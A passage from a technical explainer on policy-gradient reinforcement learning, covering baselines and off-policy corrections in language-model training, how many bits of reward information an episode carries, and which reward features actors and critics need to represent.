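Le Roux and colleagues instead keep the failures but reduce their weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce them. Their algorithm multiplies each failure's update by the importance ratio, capped at 1, and gives successes their full weight. A failure that the current policy would almost never produce therefore has almost no effect.

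With this safeguard, the best baselines were above the average reward. In a dataset where a fraction p of the responses are correct, a baseline of c gives successes a share p(1 − c)/(1 + (1 − 2p)c) of the total weight, before importance ratios are applied. If c is the average reward, this share is always 50%. Accuracy peaked when the share was 10–20%, both in a dataset with 50% correct responses and in one with 10%. By the formula, those shares correspond to a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8 in the first dataset, where the average reward is 0, and of about −0.4 to 0 in the second, where it is −0.8.

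The two groups therefore recommend moving the baseline in opposite directions for different algorithms. Uncorrected updates need a low baseline to keep failures from dominating the update. Once the importance ratio limits the effect of failures, they become useful training data, and a higher baseline gives them more weight.

### A lower baseline as pessimism

Cao and colleagues ask which off-policy updates leave an optimal policy unchanged. Without a KL penalty, an update can do this in general only if it weights whole responses by their importance ratios, which become extremely noisy for long responses. With the penalty, the update can instead use a baseline equal to the optimal value including the penalty.

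In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the reward minus β times the log-ratio was 0.717 for both responses at the optimum. If the baseline is also 0.717, every weight is zero, so the policy does not change, whichever policy supplied the data. The group mean is always 0.717 here because both responses have that value. If the baseline is instead 0.1 lower, both responses get a weight of +0.1 and the policy moves towards the data, while a baseline 0.1 higher moves it away.

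A small drift towards the data can be useful. A dataset contains rewards for only some responses, so a policy trained on it may move to responses that seem good only because their rewards were never observed. The standard protection in offline reinforcement learning is *pessimism*, which means judging a policy by the least favourable rewards that are still consistent with the data. Cao and colleagues prove that lowering the baseline by a constant has this effect. With the plain group mean, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the algorithm could choose, whereas with the lowered baseline, the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The reduction should be proportional to one over the square root of the number of prompts in the dataset.

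The proof explains why a lower baseline can help, but it requires the KL penalty, which Arnal and colleagues treat only as an extension, and a condition on the set of possible policies. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a lower baseline will help the algorithm as they originally ran it.

### Off-policy training in language models

Language models usually train on data that are at least slightly off-policy. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this inevitable in practical systems. Even with the same weights, the program that generates responses and the one that computes gradients give the same response slightly different probabilities because of numerical differences. Asynchronous systems add a larger mismatch because they generate responses with older weights, but they can make training up to three times as fast.

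Most systems correct for this with importance ratios but limit the extreme ones. LlamaRL and AReaL, two large asynchronous systems, truncate large ratios. The training of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, left out responses with negative advantages if the probabilities the two policies assigned to them differed too much. These measures reduce variance, but Han and Hu show that truncating, masking or clipping the ratios makes the expected update depend on the level of reward again.

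In the even-sampling example, the exact ratios are 0.5 for the first action and 1.5 for the second, which bring the average score back to zero and the update to −0.375. If the algorithm truncates ratios at 1, the average score becomes 0.0625. Without a baseline, the update is then −0.19 for rewards of 1 and 3, and +6.06 for rewards of 101 and 103. To fix this, Han and Hu estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, which is −0.3125 for both pairs of rewards. When the algorithm uses one ratio for the whole response, subtracting the group mean already estimates this covariance, up to a constant factor.

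PPO and the usual form of GRPO use a separate ratio for every token, so the group mean isn't a sufficient baseline. It removes any reward that all responses to a prompt share, but not the differences in expected reward between partial responses. For example, suppose that in the two-room game with free doors, the data come from the coin-tossing agent, the baseline is its average return of 51, and the current policy picks the worse chest with probability 0.25 in both rooms. The table gives the expected update to the worse chest's logit on each visit to a room.

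| Treatment of the ratios | Room A (100 and 101 coins) | Room B (1 and 2 coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Truncated at 1 | +2.94 | −3.25 |
| Truncated at 1, with centred scores | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The choice of chest is the same in both rooms, and so is the update when the ratios are exact. When the ratios are truncated, the agent imitates the old data in the rich room and moves away from them in the poor one, because the room's value minus the baseline now multiplies an average score that isn't zero. *Score centring*, shown in the last row, subtracts the average weighted score in each state. For a language model, this average is a sum over the vocabulary, which is feasible to compute at every token.

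In a language model, the state's value is the chance that a partial response will end in a correct answer. With truncated token-level ratios and no score centring, training pushes the model somewhat more toward imitating the older policy on tokens that follow a promising start, and somewhat away from it on tokens that follow a poor one. With rewards of 0 and 1, the value and the group mean differ by at most 1, so the effect is far smaller than in the game. It disappears wherever the algorithm leaves the ratios unchanged.

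The advantages in a group sum to zero, but the loss multiplies each one by the response's log-probability under the current policy. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that in asynchronous training, where the data is stale, these log-probabilities can differ in scale between successes and failures, so that one of the two dominates the loss and training becomes unstable.

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between the weights on successes and failures while training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems. With rewards of 0 and 1, any positive weight for successes and negative weight for failures can be written as the difference between the reward and some baseline, multiplied by a scale factor. For a single prompt and on-policy data, changing the balance would therefore change the size of the expected update but not its direction.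 In practice, emphasising successes made the policy lose entropy quickly. Emphasising failures kept entropy high and gave fast early progress, but later reduced the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed. The baseline may not be the only cause, because the scale factor also varies with a prompt's difficulty, which changes which problems the model learns from most.

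## How much reward information one episode carries

The baseline identity determines which differences in reward can reach the actor, but not how much the actor can learn about them from one episode. If the only reward is a pass or a fail at the end, the actor can learn at most 1 bit, however long the episode is.

### Bits in a pass-or-fail reward

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so unlikely outcomes carry more. *Entropy* is the average over all possible outcomes. For a response that passes with probability p, it is

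H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The entropy of a pass/fail reward is 1 bit at a success rate of 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at 0.01. At 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts on average, while a fail carries 0.014 bits because it was almost certain. Entropy is an upper bound on how much someone can learn from the reward, since someone who could already tell which responses are right would learn nothing from it.

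*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with pretraining, where a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. An episode of reasoning can run to more than 10,000 tokens and still provide at most 1 bit.

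### Groups with identical rewards

With a group-mean baseline, a group of eight responses produces no update if all pass or all fail, because every reward equals the mean. The actor therefore receives no information about which of the two happened. If each response passes independently with probability p, the probability of identical rewards is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Entropy of one reward, in bits | Probability that all eight rewards are identical |
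|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.083 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

How many bits we lose by subtracting the mean depends on what we already know about the problem. Eight binary rewards can form 256 patterns, and subtracting the mean merges only two of them, all successes and all failures. If we know the success rate, we lose at most 0.008 bits. But if the problem is equally likely to be one the model always solves or one it never solves, the first group's rewards carry exactly 1 bit, enough to identify which kind of problem it is. Subtracting the mean removes that bit.

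Changing the baseline would not help the actor when every response to a prompt earns the same reward, because the expected update would still be zero.

When a group contains both passes and failures, the update points in the direction of the passes' average score minus the failures' average score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the original form of GRPO multiplies this difference by √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G responses pass. For eight responses, the factor is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when one or seven pass, and 0 when none or all pass.

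Identical rewards are a problem when the shared behaviour is bad. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that eight unsafe responses with the same reward produce no reward-driven update. In its experiments, GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The paper suggests that most groups in the small set soon had identical rewards, although it did not count those groups.

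Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied a more serious failure. They gave a 3-billion-parameter programming model different amounts of supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions), then applied GRPO with groups of eight. The version with the most fine-tuning had the highest success rate before GRPO, 0.187, and the worst results after it. In one run, its success rate on test problems was 0.085 after 50 steps and 0.02 after 200. At a rate of 0.02, about 85% of groups contain only failures. The zero updates from these groups can explain why the model was slow to recover, but not why its success rate fell. Aphale and Liu attribute part of the decline to the optimiser's leftover momentum and to weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step.

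*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for groups with identical rewards. DAPO detects these groups and samples again, GRESO predicts which prompts will produce them and skips those prompts, and RL-ZVP gives their tokens non-zero weights based on the policy's entropy. The first two use more of the compute on problems with differences in reward, but the actor still gets no information about whether it had mastered the problems left out.

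### The argument from adapters

John Schulman argued in *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) that if reinforcement learning provides so few bits, a small change to a model should be enough to store them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an *adapter*. The adapter's rank sets its size, and rank 1 is the smallest.

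The argument treats the reward function as the unknown and asks how much one update can reveal about it.

1. A REINFORCE update is the score of the sampled response times its advantage.
2. The model samples the response from its current policy, without consulting the reward function. Given the policy and the history of training, the score therefore contains no new information about the reward function.
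3. All the new information has to come through the advantage, so the update can't carry more bits than the advantage's entropy.

The limit on reward information per episode doesn't grow with the length of the response or the size of the model. Schulman writes it as O(1) bits per episode, meaning a constant, and takes that constant to be about 1. Supervised learning provides information at every token, so the total grows with the length of the text.

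In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each. At 1 bit per sample, that is about 320,000 bits of reward information. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning to within experimental noise.

The result agrees with the estimate but is a weak test of it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random token sequences, whose information content is known exactly (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*). Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. At that rate, 3 million parameters hold at least 6 million bits, so the adapter would have had enough room even if each episode had carried 10 bits.

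The figure of 320,000 bits is also probably too high. If a problem has one right final answer, 32 rewards can show only which of the model's different answers is right, or that none of them is. That leaves at most 33 possibilities, so the rewards carry at most about 5 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits in total.

### Updates of a few hundred bits

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested far smaller updates. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices turn into changes to all the model's weight matrices. With 13 trained parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters it reached 95%. The training run used 7,500 problems, four samples per problem and three passes, so its rewards could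 have carried up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times the 208 bits that held most of the improvement.

Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the many details in an example solution that don't matter for getting the answer right, which supervised learning has to store along with those that do. In reinforcement learning, only the features that go with success are consistently rewarded, and the rest average out over many samples. However, the supervised model also learned from solutions it had not written, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own, so the number of bits may not be the only cause.

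These experiments covered only mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the finding to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries. They trained an ordinary adapter with reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny one to imitate the resulting model. The tiny adapters kept 84–97% of the performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. A small update can therefore store most of what training achieved, even when training used a larger one to find it.

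### Testing the limit

The 1-bit limit comes from having one pass-or-fail reward per episode, not from policy gradients. A reward with 16 possible levels can carry up to 4 bits, and an episode with 100 separate pass-or-fail checks can carry up to 100 bits. REINFORCE works with either. A critic can give every token its own advantage, but it doesn't raise the limit because it learned its predictions from the same rewards. Schulman notes that the limit is not fundamental to reinforcement learning. An agent that also learned to predict what it observes could extract much more information from the same episode.

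Rare successes may not offer a way around the limit. A pass at a success rate of 0.01 carries 6.6 bits, but an actor may absorb little of this, as Tan and colleagues' experiments show. They planted secret two-digit codes, each worth about 6.6 bits, in a set of training questions and rewarded the model for answering with the right code. One rewarded guess is enough to identify a code completely. For each of the most frequent secrets, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, of which between 0 and 10 were right. Even for the code the model guessed correctly 10 times, the information needed to specify the code under the model's probabilities fell by only 0.48 bits. Supervised fine-tuning on the same codes stored 92% of their bits.

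A policy-gradient step changes the probability of a response only slightly, however surprising the reward was, but the changes from frequent successes add up. On three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already, GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, compared with 193 for supervised fine-tuning at about the same final accuracy. The model had sampled these answers many times, and each rewarded sample contained the full answer. A pass-or-fail reward therefore limits the learning of answers the actor rarely produces much more than it limits the reinforcement of answers it already gives.

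A few bits can still change behaviour greatly. Ten bits are enough to select one of 1,024 behaviours, each of which may be as complex as the pretrained model allows. Morris and colleagues suggest that their models already had the knowledge to solve the problems and that training changed only their style, for example by making solutions longer. This is supported by a difference between their baselines. The untrained Qwen model scored 76% in their main experiment but 88.2% on the same benchmark in a table whose baselines come from another group's tests, so part of the gain to 91% may come from adapting to the format of the test. Format is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because training 13 parameters also raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

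The number of trained parameters needed to reach a given performance also depends on the pretrained model. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones.

### Information in an optimal policy

A trained policy can contain far more information than one episode provides. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated that an optimal policy contains n log₂ m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions available in each state.

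The calculation assumes an observer who knows the reward function and considers all possible transition probabilities of the environment equally likely. The reward is a non-constant function of the state. A deterministic policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies. Swapping the labels of the actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely environment where another is. Each policy is therefore optimal in the same share of environments, and learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, whose logarithm is n log m.

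With three states and two actions, the optimal policy is one of eight, so identifying it provides 3 bits. With 1,000 states and four actions, identifying it provides 2,000 bits. An agent may still need fewer than 2,000 pass-or-fail episodes to learn the second policy. Schulman's argument concerns information about an unknown reward function, whereas Harwood and colleagues treat the reward function as known and the environment as unknown. Which states an agent visits depends on the environment, so an episode's scores carry information about the environment in addition to the reward. A language model gets no such information from writing a response, because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token.

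The result also doesn't cover how a network stores this information. It would hold even if the network stored only a list of the best action in each state. An observer who didn't know the reward function would learn less about the environment from that list than one who did.

### What a bit count says about content

A small update limits how much a model can overfit its training prompts, because it can't store the answers to thousands of problems. Zhu and colleagues prove that the model's average reward on those prompts can exceed its average on new prompts from the same source by at most an amount roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the update's size in bits to the number of prompts. For a 208-bit update and 7,500 prompts, their formula limits the gap to about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, if we sample enough responses to each prompt.

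The number of bits measures how much a particular model still lacked. It does not identify what the update contains, and it depends on the base model as well as the training data. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured how far they could compress an adapter while keeping 90% of the gain from supervised fine-tuning. The same datasets required different numbers of bits on different base models, and the ranking of datasets by bits required could change from one model to another.

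Entropy also depends only on the probabilities of the rewards, not their values. If half of all responses pass, each reward carries 1 bit whether the two possible rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 1,001. The action gaps are 1,000 times as large in the second case as in the first. A bit count therefore cannot show whether an actor has learned the size of a gap, learned only which action is better, or learned something about absolute return.

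## Which reward features a policy network needs

A policy network first turns an observation into internal features, its *representation*, and then turns those features into logits. To choose well, the actor needs features that distinguish between situations that call for different choices, but it doesn't need them to distinguish between situations that differ only in how good they are.

In the two-room game with free doors, room A's chests hold 100 and 101 coins and room B's hold 1 and 2. If the better chest is on the right in both rooms, an actor with identical features for both rooms can still open the better chest every time. It could not do this in the original game, where the better chest was on the left in the gold room and on the right in the copper room.

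### Sufficient representations

A representation is *sufficient* for some quantity if that quantity is the same for any two states with the same features. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines two versions. A π\*-sufficient representation gives two states the same features only if the optimal policy is the same in both. A Q\*-sufficient representation does so only if every action has the same optimal value in both. The second condition implies the first, because the action values determine the best action.

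Older work studies the same question under the name *state abstraction*, in which a function merges states into groups and the agent observes only the group. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. A grid N squares wide and M long has N × M states, but moving sideways changes neither the best action nor its value, so M groups are enough.

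Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the rules for merging states into five types. From strictest to loosest, two states must agree on

- their rewards and transitions,
- their action values under every policy,
- their optimal action values,
- their best action and its value, or
- their best action only.

The actor's training signal suggests another rule, which merges states with equal action gaps. Cao and Zhou (2024), in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, show that this rule is looser than requiring equal optimal action values and stricter than requiring the same best action. The second and third rows of this table are their examples, and the last row is the example of the gold and copper rooms.

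| Values of two actions in each state | Equal action values | Equal gaps | Same best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7) and (4, 7) | yes | yes | yes |
| (4, 7) and (0, 3) | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 2) and (0, 5) | no | no | yes |
| (10, 8) and (1, 3) | no | no | no |

The right rule for an actor depends on its loss. Without regularisation, the actor only needs to identify the best action, so it can merge the states in the first three rows. With an entropy bonus, the optimal action probabilities also depend on the size of the gap. If the bonus has a weight of 1 and the episode ends after this choice, the second action should have a probability of 0.88 when the gap is 2 and 0.99 when it is 5. A regularised actor therefore has to distinguish the states in the third row but can still merge those in the second.

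### Representing a good policy and learning it

An agent can learn a good policy only if its representation can express it, but that isn't sufficient. In Cao and Zhou's example, which is much like the two-room game, one state has action values of 100 and 101 and another has 0 and 1. The gaps are equal, so the rule merges the two states. In an earlier state, one action gives no immediate reward and leads to the higher-value state, while the other gives an immediate reward of 50 and leads to the lower-value state. With γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 0.9 × 101 = 90.9 and the second 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 50.9. A planner that works only with merged states gives both destinations the same value, so the second action appears better by 50.

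Merging states just because they share a best action causes the same kind of failure. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning and Q-learning can then produce a suboptimal policy, although methods that search directly for a policy may still work. Planning and Q-learning evaluate an action using the estimated value of the next state, so merging two states with different values can lead to the wrong choice between actions that reach them. An actor trained with REINFORCE would still receive the right returns for the earlier choice, even if its features were the same for the rich and the poor state.

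Actor–critic methods can fail in the same way as the planner if they use the critic's predictions in place of later rewards. The critic then has to distinguish the rich state from the poor one, which it cannot do if it and the actor share features that merge the two states. Training needs information about absolute return, which can come from the critic or from the returns themselves.

A half-trained actor may also need to distinguish states that a fully trained one can treat alike. For example, suppose the shortest path crosses a meadow in one state and follows a narrow ledge in another. A fully trained actor should take the shortest path in both states, but a half-trained one might fall off the ledge and so should take a longer path there.

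### Sorting the features

Cao and Zhou give a test for whether a feature of the state can affect any action gap. They write the reward as a sum of terms, then trace which present and future terms the feature affects and which ones the current action affects. If the feature and the action have no terms in common, the feature cancels from every gap. If they both affect some term, the feature generally matters, unless its effects happen to cancel exactly.

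A retailer deciding whether to run a promotion can ignore the weather if good weather brings in 50 more customers with or without the promotion, but needs the forecast if the promotion works better in good weather. Cao and Zhou cite a similar result that the order in which to discharge hospital patients depends on how much another day in hospital would change each patient's risk of readmission, not on how high the risk is.

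The table applies the test to seven features, where a feature is something that can vary between observations. A constant in the reward function, such as a bonus of 1 per step in every episode, can change which action is best, but the actor's weights can store the resulting preference without a feature that tracks the bonus.

| Feature | Does the actor need it? | Reason | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
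| Score so far | No | No action changes past rewards | The game pays for reaching a certain total |
| Difficulty of the game level | No | It lowers the return of every action equally | The agent can decline, or hard game levels need different tactics |
| Fixed bonus per episode | No | The agent receives it whatever it does | Some action forfeits it |
| Per-step bonus | No | Every action leads to the same number of bonuses | The bonus varies and actions affect the episode's length |
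| Time remaining | No | The same action is best at any time | A deadline rules out some options |
| Action-specific cost | Yes | It changes one action's value and not the others | It never changes which action is best |
| Direction to a goal | Yes | It determines which move is best | The goal is always in the same direction |

The score matters when the reward depends on the total. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for finishing with at least 100 points and 0 otherwise, and the last move is a choice between 4 certain points and an even chance of 10. A player with 97 points should take the 4, and a player with 95 should gamble. If the reward is instead the number of points, gambling is better at any score because it gains 5 points on average.

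Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels of Ninja, a platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. The opening scenes differ only in background colour, and the best action in both is to run right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount of 0.99 their starting values are about 7.9 and 6.1. A critic has to distinguish the two openings to predict these values, and may do so by memorising which background goes with the shorter level. An actor can ignore the background, and it doesn't need to work out the direction to the goal either, because the goal is always to the right in this game.

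Time remaining affects the value of almost any state but only sometimes affects which action is best. Suppose an agent can collect either a gold coin worth 10, five steps away, or a silver coin worth 3, two steps away. It should go for the gold when at least five steps remain and for the silver when only two to four remain. Without discounting, the best choice is the same anywhere from 5 to 500 remaining steps, so the actor doesn't need the exact count within that range.

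An action's penalty can change the gaps between action values without changing the best action. In Walsh and colleagues' grid world, a state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter, and one action changes the colour with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The optimal action values depend on X, Y and colour. The best action and its value depend only on X and Y, and the best action alone depends only on X. An unregularised actor could therefore ignore the colour, but an actor that had to reproduce every gap would need it.

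Whether an agent can influence a feature is a poor guide to whether the agent needs to know it. A driver cannot control a traffic light, for example, but has to know its colour. Rakelly and colleagues prove that a representation trained only to identify which action led from one state to another can lose such information, since the light's colour may carry no information about the driver's last action.

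### Two internal states on an assembly line

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compare the smallest representations an actor and a critic could use for the same task. Their agent inspects parts on an assembly line. It observes the specifications, all the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, which it accepts or rejects. A correct decision earns more reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode early. The number and types of parts vary between game levels.

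They call a representation optimal if it allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest internal states. The actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept this part" and one for "reject it", because the optimal policy makes no other distinction, however many shapes and specifications exist.

The critic needs one internal state for each possible value. If a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0 and γ is 1, an optimal agent with n parts left will earn n. For a line of ten parts, the critic therefore needs ten internal states during the inspection, one for each number of parts left. That number doesn't depend on whether the current part is defective, so the critic's minimal representation isn't enough for the optimal policy.

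If half the parts are defective, an agent that knows only the count does best by rejecting everything. It is right half the time and never ends the episode early, so it earns 5 on average instead of 10. If defects were rare enough, accepting everything would be better, but still not optimal. The actor's two internal states are no more useful to the critic, because the actor can be in the "accept this part" state at both the first part and the last.

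The two-state result relies on merging states with the same best action. Under the optimal policy, rejecting a good part always reduces the return by 1, but accepting a defective part reduces it by n because it forfeits all later rewards. An actor with an entropy bonus should therefore reject defective parts with higher probability early in the episode than at the end, so it would need some information about how many parts are left.

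### Features that raise every logit equally

Let f be an internal feature of an actor with a softmax output, and let w(a) be the amount by which the logit of action a rises when f rises by 1. If w(a) is the same for every action, f is useless to the actor, because changing f adds the same number to all the logits and the softmax still gives the same probabilities.

Such a feature also receives no gradient from the actor's loss. Each logit's gradient is its score times the advantage, and the scores add up to zero because the probabilities add up to one. The gradient for f is the sum of the logit gradients, each multiplied by its weight w. When the weights are equal, this sum is w × 0 = 0.

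In the gold room, an agent that chooses each chest with probability ½ and opens the left one has an advantage of +1, so the gradients for the left and right logits are +½ and −½. If f raises both logits by 0.3, its gradient is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. If f raises the left logit by 0.5 and the right by 0.1, its gradient is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2.

Unlike the baseline identity, which holds only on average, this result holds for every sample. It also holds for off-policy data and for any baseline. It still holds with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, because both depend only on the probabilities. The feature can be in any layer, as long as it changes every logit by the same total amount. However, the argument requires a softmax. When a network outputs the mean force for a robot's joint, any feature that shifts the output changes the policy.

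In a newly initialised network, a feature that tracks absolute return will almost certainly have unequal weights to the action logits, so it will affect some logits more than others and receive some gradient. If the actor can already identify the better action from other features, the unequal weights only cause mistakes, and training tends to make them more equal. Once they are equal, the feature no longer receives gradient through them, but it may remain in the network.

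### From "need not" to "does not"

The argument that an actor doesn't represent absolute return has three steps.

1. The actor's expected update contains the advantages in each state but not the return that all actions share.
2. An actor can therefore learn to act optimally without representing the shared return.
3. Therefore it does not represent it.

Step 1 is the baseline identity, which requires on-policy data or an exact correction. Step 2 is correct if the training signal comes from the return that follows each choice or from a separate critic. Step 3 doesn't follow, because a network can contain information it doesn't need.

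A network may compute absolute returns as a step toward computing a gap. Suppose the agent in the corridor can see into both rooms through windows and read the amounts in ten chests on each side. It should pick the room with the chest that holds the most. A simple method is to find the largest amount in each room and compare the two, which takes 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 comparisons. But the largest amount in a room is the room's absolute return under the optimal policy, and the larger of the two is the corridor's. The network could avoid representing these amounts by comparing every chest on the left with every chest on the right, which takes 100 comparisons, or by first subtracting one chest's amount from all the others. Because adding a constant to every chest doesn't change the answer, a method that ignores the constant always exists. But training rewards the right choice of door regardless of which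 method the network uses.

An actor can also use absolute return to tell states apart. In the original two-room game, the coin-tossing policy gives the gold room a value of 9 and the copper room a value of 2. A feature f equal to the value would let the actor pick the better chest in each room, for instance by making the left logit exceed the right by f − 5.5. A feature that is +1 in the gold room and −1 in the copper room would work too, and the value equals 5.5 + 3.5 times that feature. Someone who examined an actor with either feature could therefore recover each room's value from it, even if the actor used the feature only to tell the rooms apart.

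Even a useless feature may survive training. An untrained network computes thousands of arbitrary functions of its input, and if the screen shows the number of coins, some of these functions will vary with that number. A zero gradient doesn't remove them. Weight decay shrinks weights that the gradient doesn't maintain, and a small network may reuse its capacity for something more helpful, but both effects can be weak.

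Removing such information reliably requires training the actor's features not to carry it, as Raileanu and Fergus did for time remaining. They trained a second network to guess from those features which of two observations in an episode came first, and trained the features to make the guess as uncertain as possible. They expect this to help mainly in partially observed tasks with a goal and episodes of varying length. The training would remove information the actor needs in tasks where a deadline affects the best action.

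In a shared network, the critic's loss trains features for predicting absolute return, including ones that raise all logits equally. Raileanu and Fergus argue that the critic's gradients are denser and less noisy than the policy gradient and account for much of the network's learning of useful features from images. They cite earlier experiments in which fully separate networks made no visible progress on many games. However, Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks outperformed shared ones, so an actor can learn good features without the critic's gradients.

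Reward features could also come from pretraining. A language model that has learned to predict text may have features for whether a solution is going well, since a promising proof and a confused one tend to continue differently. Such features would be close to an estimate of the return from a partial response. Reinforcement learning may leave them in place, especially when it updates very few parameters, such as the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained.

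Some actors also receive past rewards as input. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose only input was the history of rewards and actions. In one task, the policy moved a point to a target and received a higher reward the closer the point got. On a line, a policy can find the right direction by checking whether its last move raised the reward. On the target task, these policies reached 95% of the performance of policies that observed the full state. They reached 66% on balancing a pole and 70% on a car-racing game. They had to represent reward because they had no other information about where they were.

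The approach needs a reward that varies throughout the task, and the training also included a loss for imitating an expert with access to the state. When Byrd and colleagues extended the point task to six dimensions, the reward-only policy achieved 57% of the maximum reward, compared with 99% for the policy that observed the state. The baseline identity does not affect these results, because it limits what an actor learns from reward as a training signal, not what the actor can observe.

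### What "must represent" can mean

We can defend a claim that an actor must represent something if we tie the claim to the actor's performance. An actor that behaves optimally must distinguish any two states it visits that have no best action in common. If it must also match the probabilities of a regularised optimal policy, it has to distinguish visited states whose action-value gaps imply different probabilities. Neither condition requires a separate "reward" feature or any particular format.

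When an actor fails to make a distinction, it loses the difference in reward between the best action and the one it takes. Suppose a coin toss places the agent in the gold or copper room, and the actor's features are the same in both. Opening the left chest every time earns (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 on average, and so does opening the right one every time. An actor that can tell the rooms apart earns (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. The actor that can't tell them apart earns 1 less on average because it opens the worse chest half the time, and that chest gives 2 less than the better one.

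If the agent chooses the door itself, the optimal policy always goes to the gold room. An actor that can't tell the rooms apart can earn the maximum reward by always opening the left chest, since it never enters the copper room. What an actor must represent therefore depends on which rooms its policy visits, as well as on the reward function.

An actor doesn't have to distinguish two states with the same gaps between action values, however different the states' absolute returns. This gives some reason to expect a separate actor trained from scratch to represent absolute return less accurately than its critic does, because only the critic is trained directly to predict it. The actor may still contain this information. Being able to predict a state's value from the actor's features doesn't by itself show that the actor uses the value to choose actions. To show that, an experimenter would have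 to change the feature that encodes the value and find that the differences between the logits change.

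## What measurements of trained actors and critics show

An actor can choose well without representing absolute return, but researchers have found a good deal of information about absolute return in trained actors, both in agents that play video games and in language models.

### Mutual information and probes

The *mutual information* between two quantities is the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. In terms of entropy, it is

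I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose a coin toss places the agent in the gold room or the copper room, and one of its internal features indicates the room correctly 90% of the time. The room and the feature each have an entropy of 1 bit. The pair has 1.47 bits, 1 for the room and 0.47 for whether the feature is correct. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the feature were always correct and 0 if it were unrelated to the room.

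Since the two rooms have different values, the feature also carries 0.53 bits about value. We cannot determine from mutual information whether the feature estimates value or just labels the room.

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's features without changing the network. If the probe predicts well on new data, the features contain the information in a form the probe can read. Success with a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the features, is stronger evidence that the network has already computed the quantity than success with a larger probe, which may do some of the computing itself.

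Both methods can show that information is present, but an experimenter has to alter the feature to test whether the network uses it.

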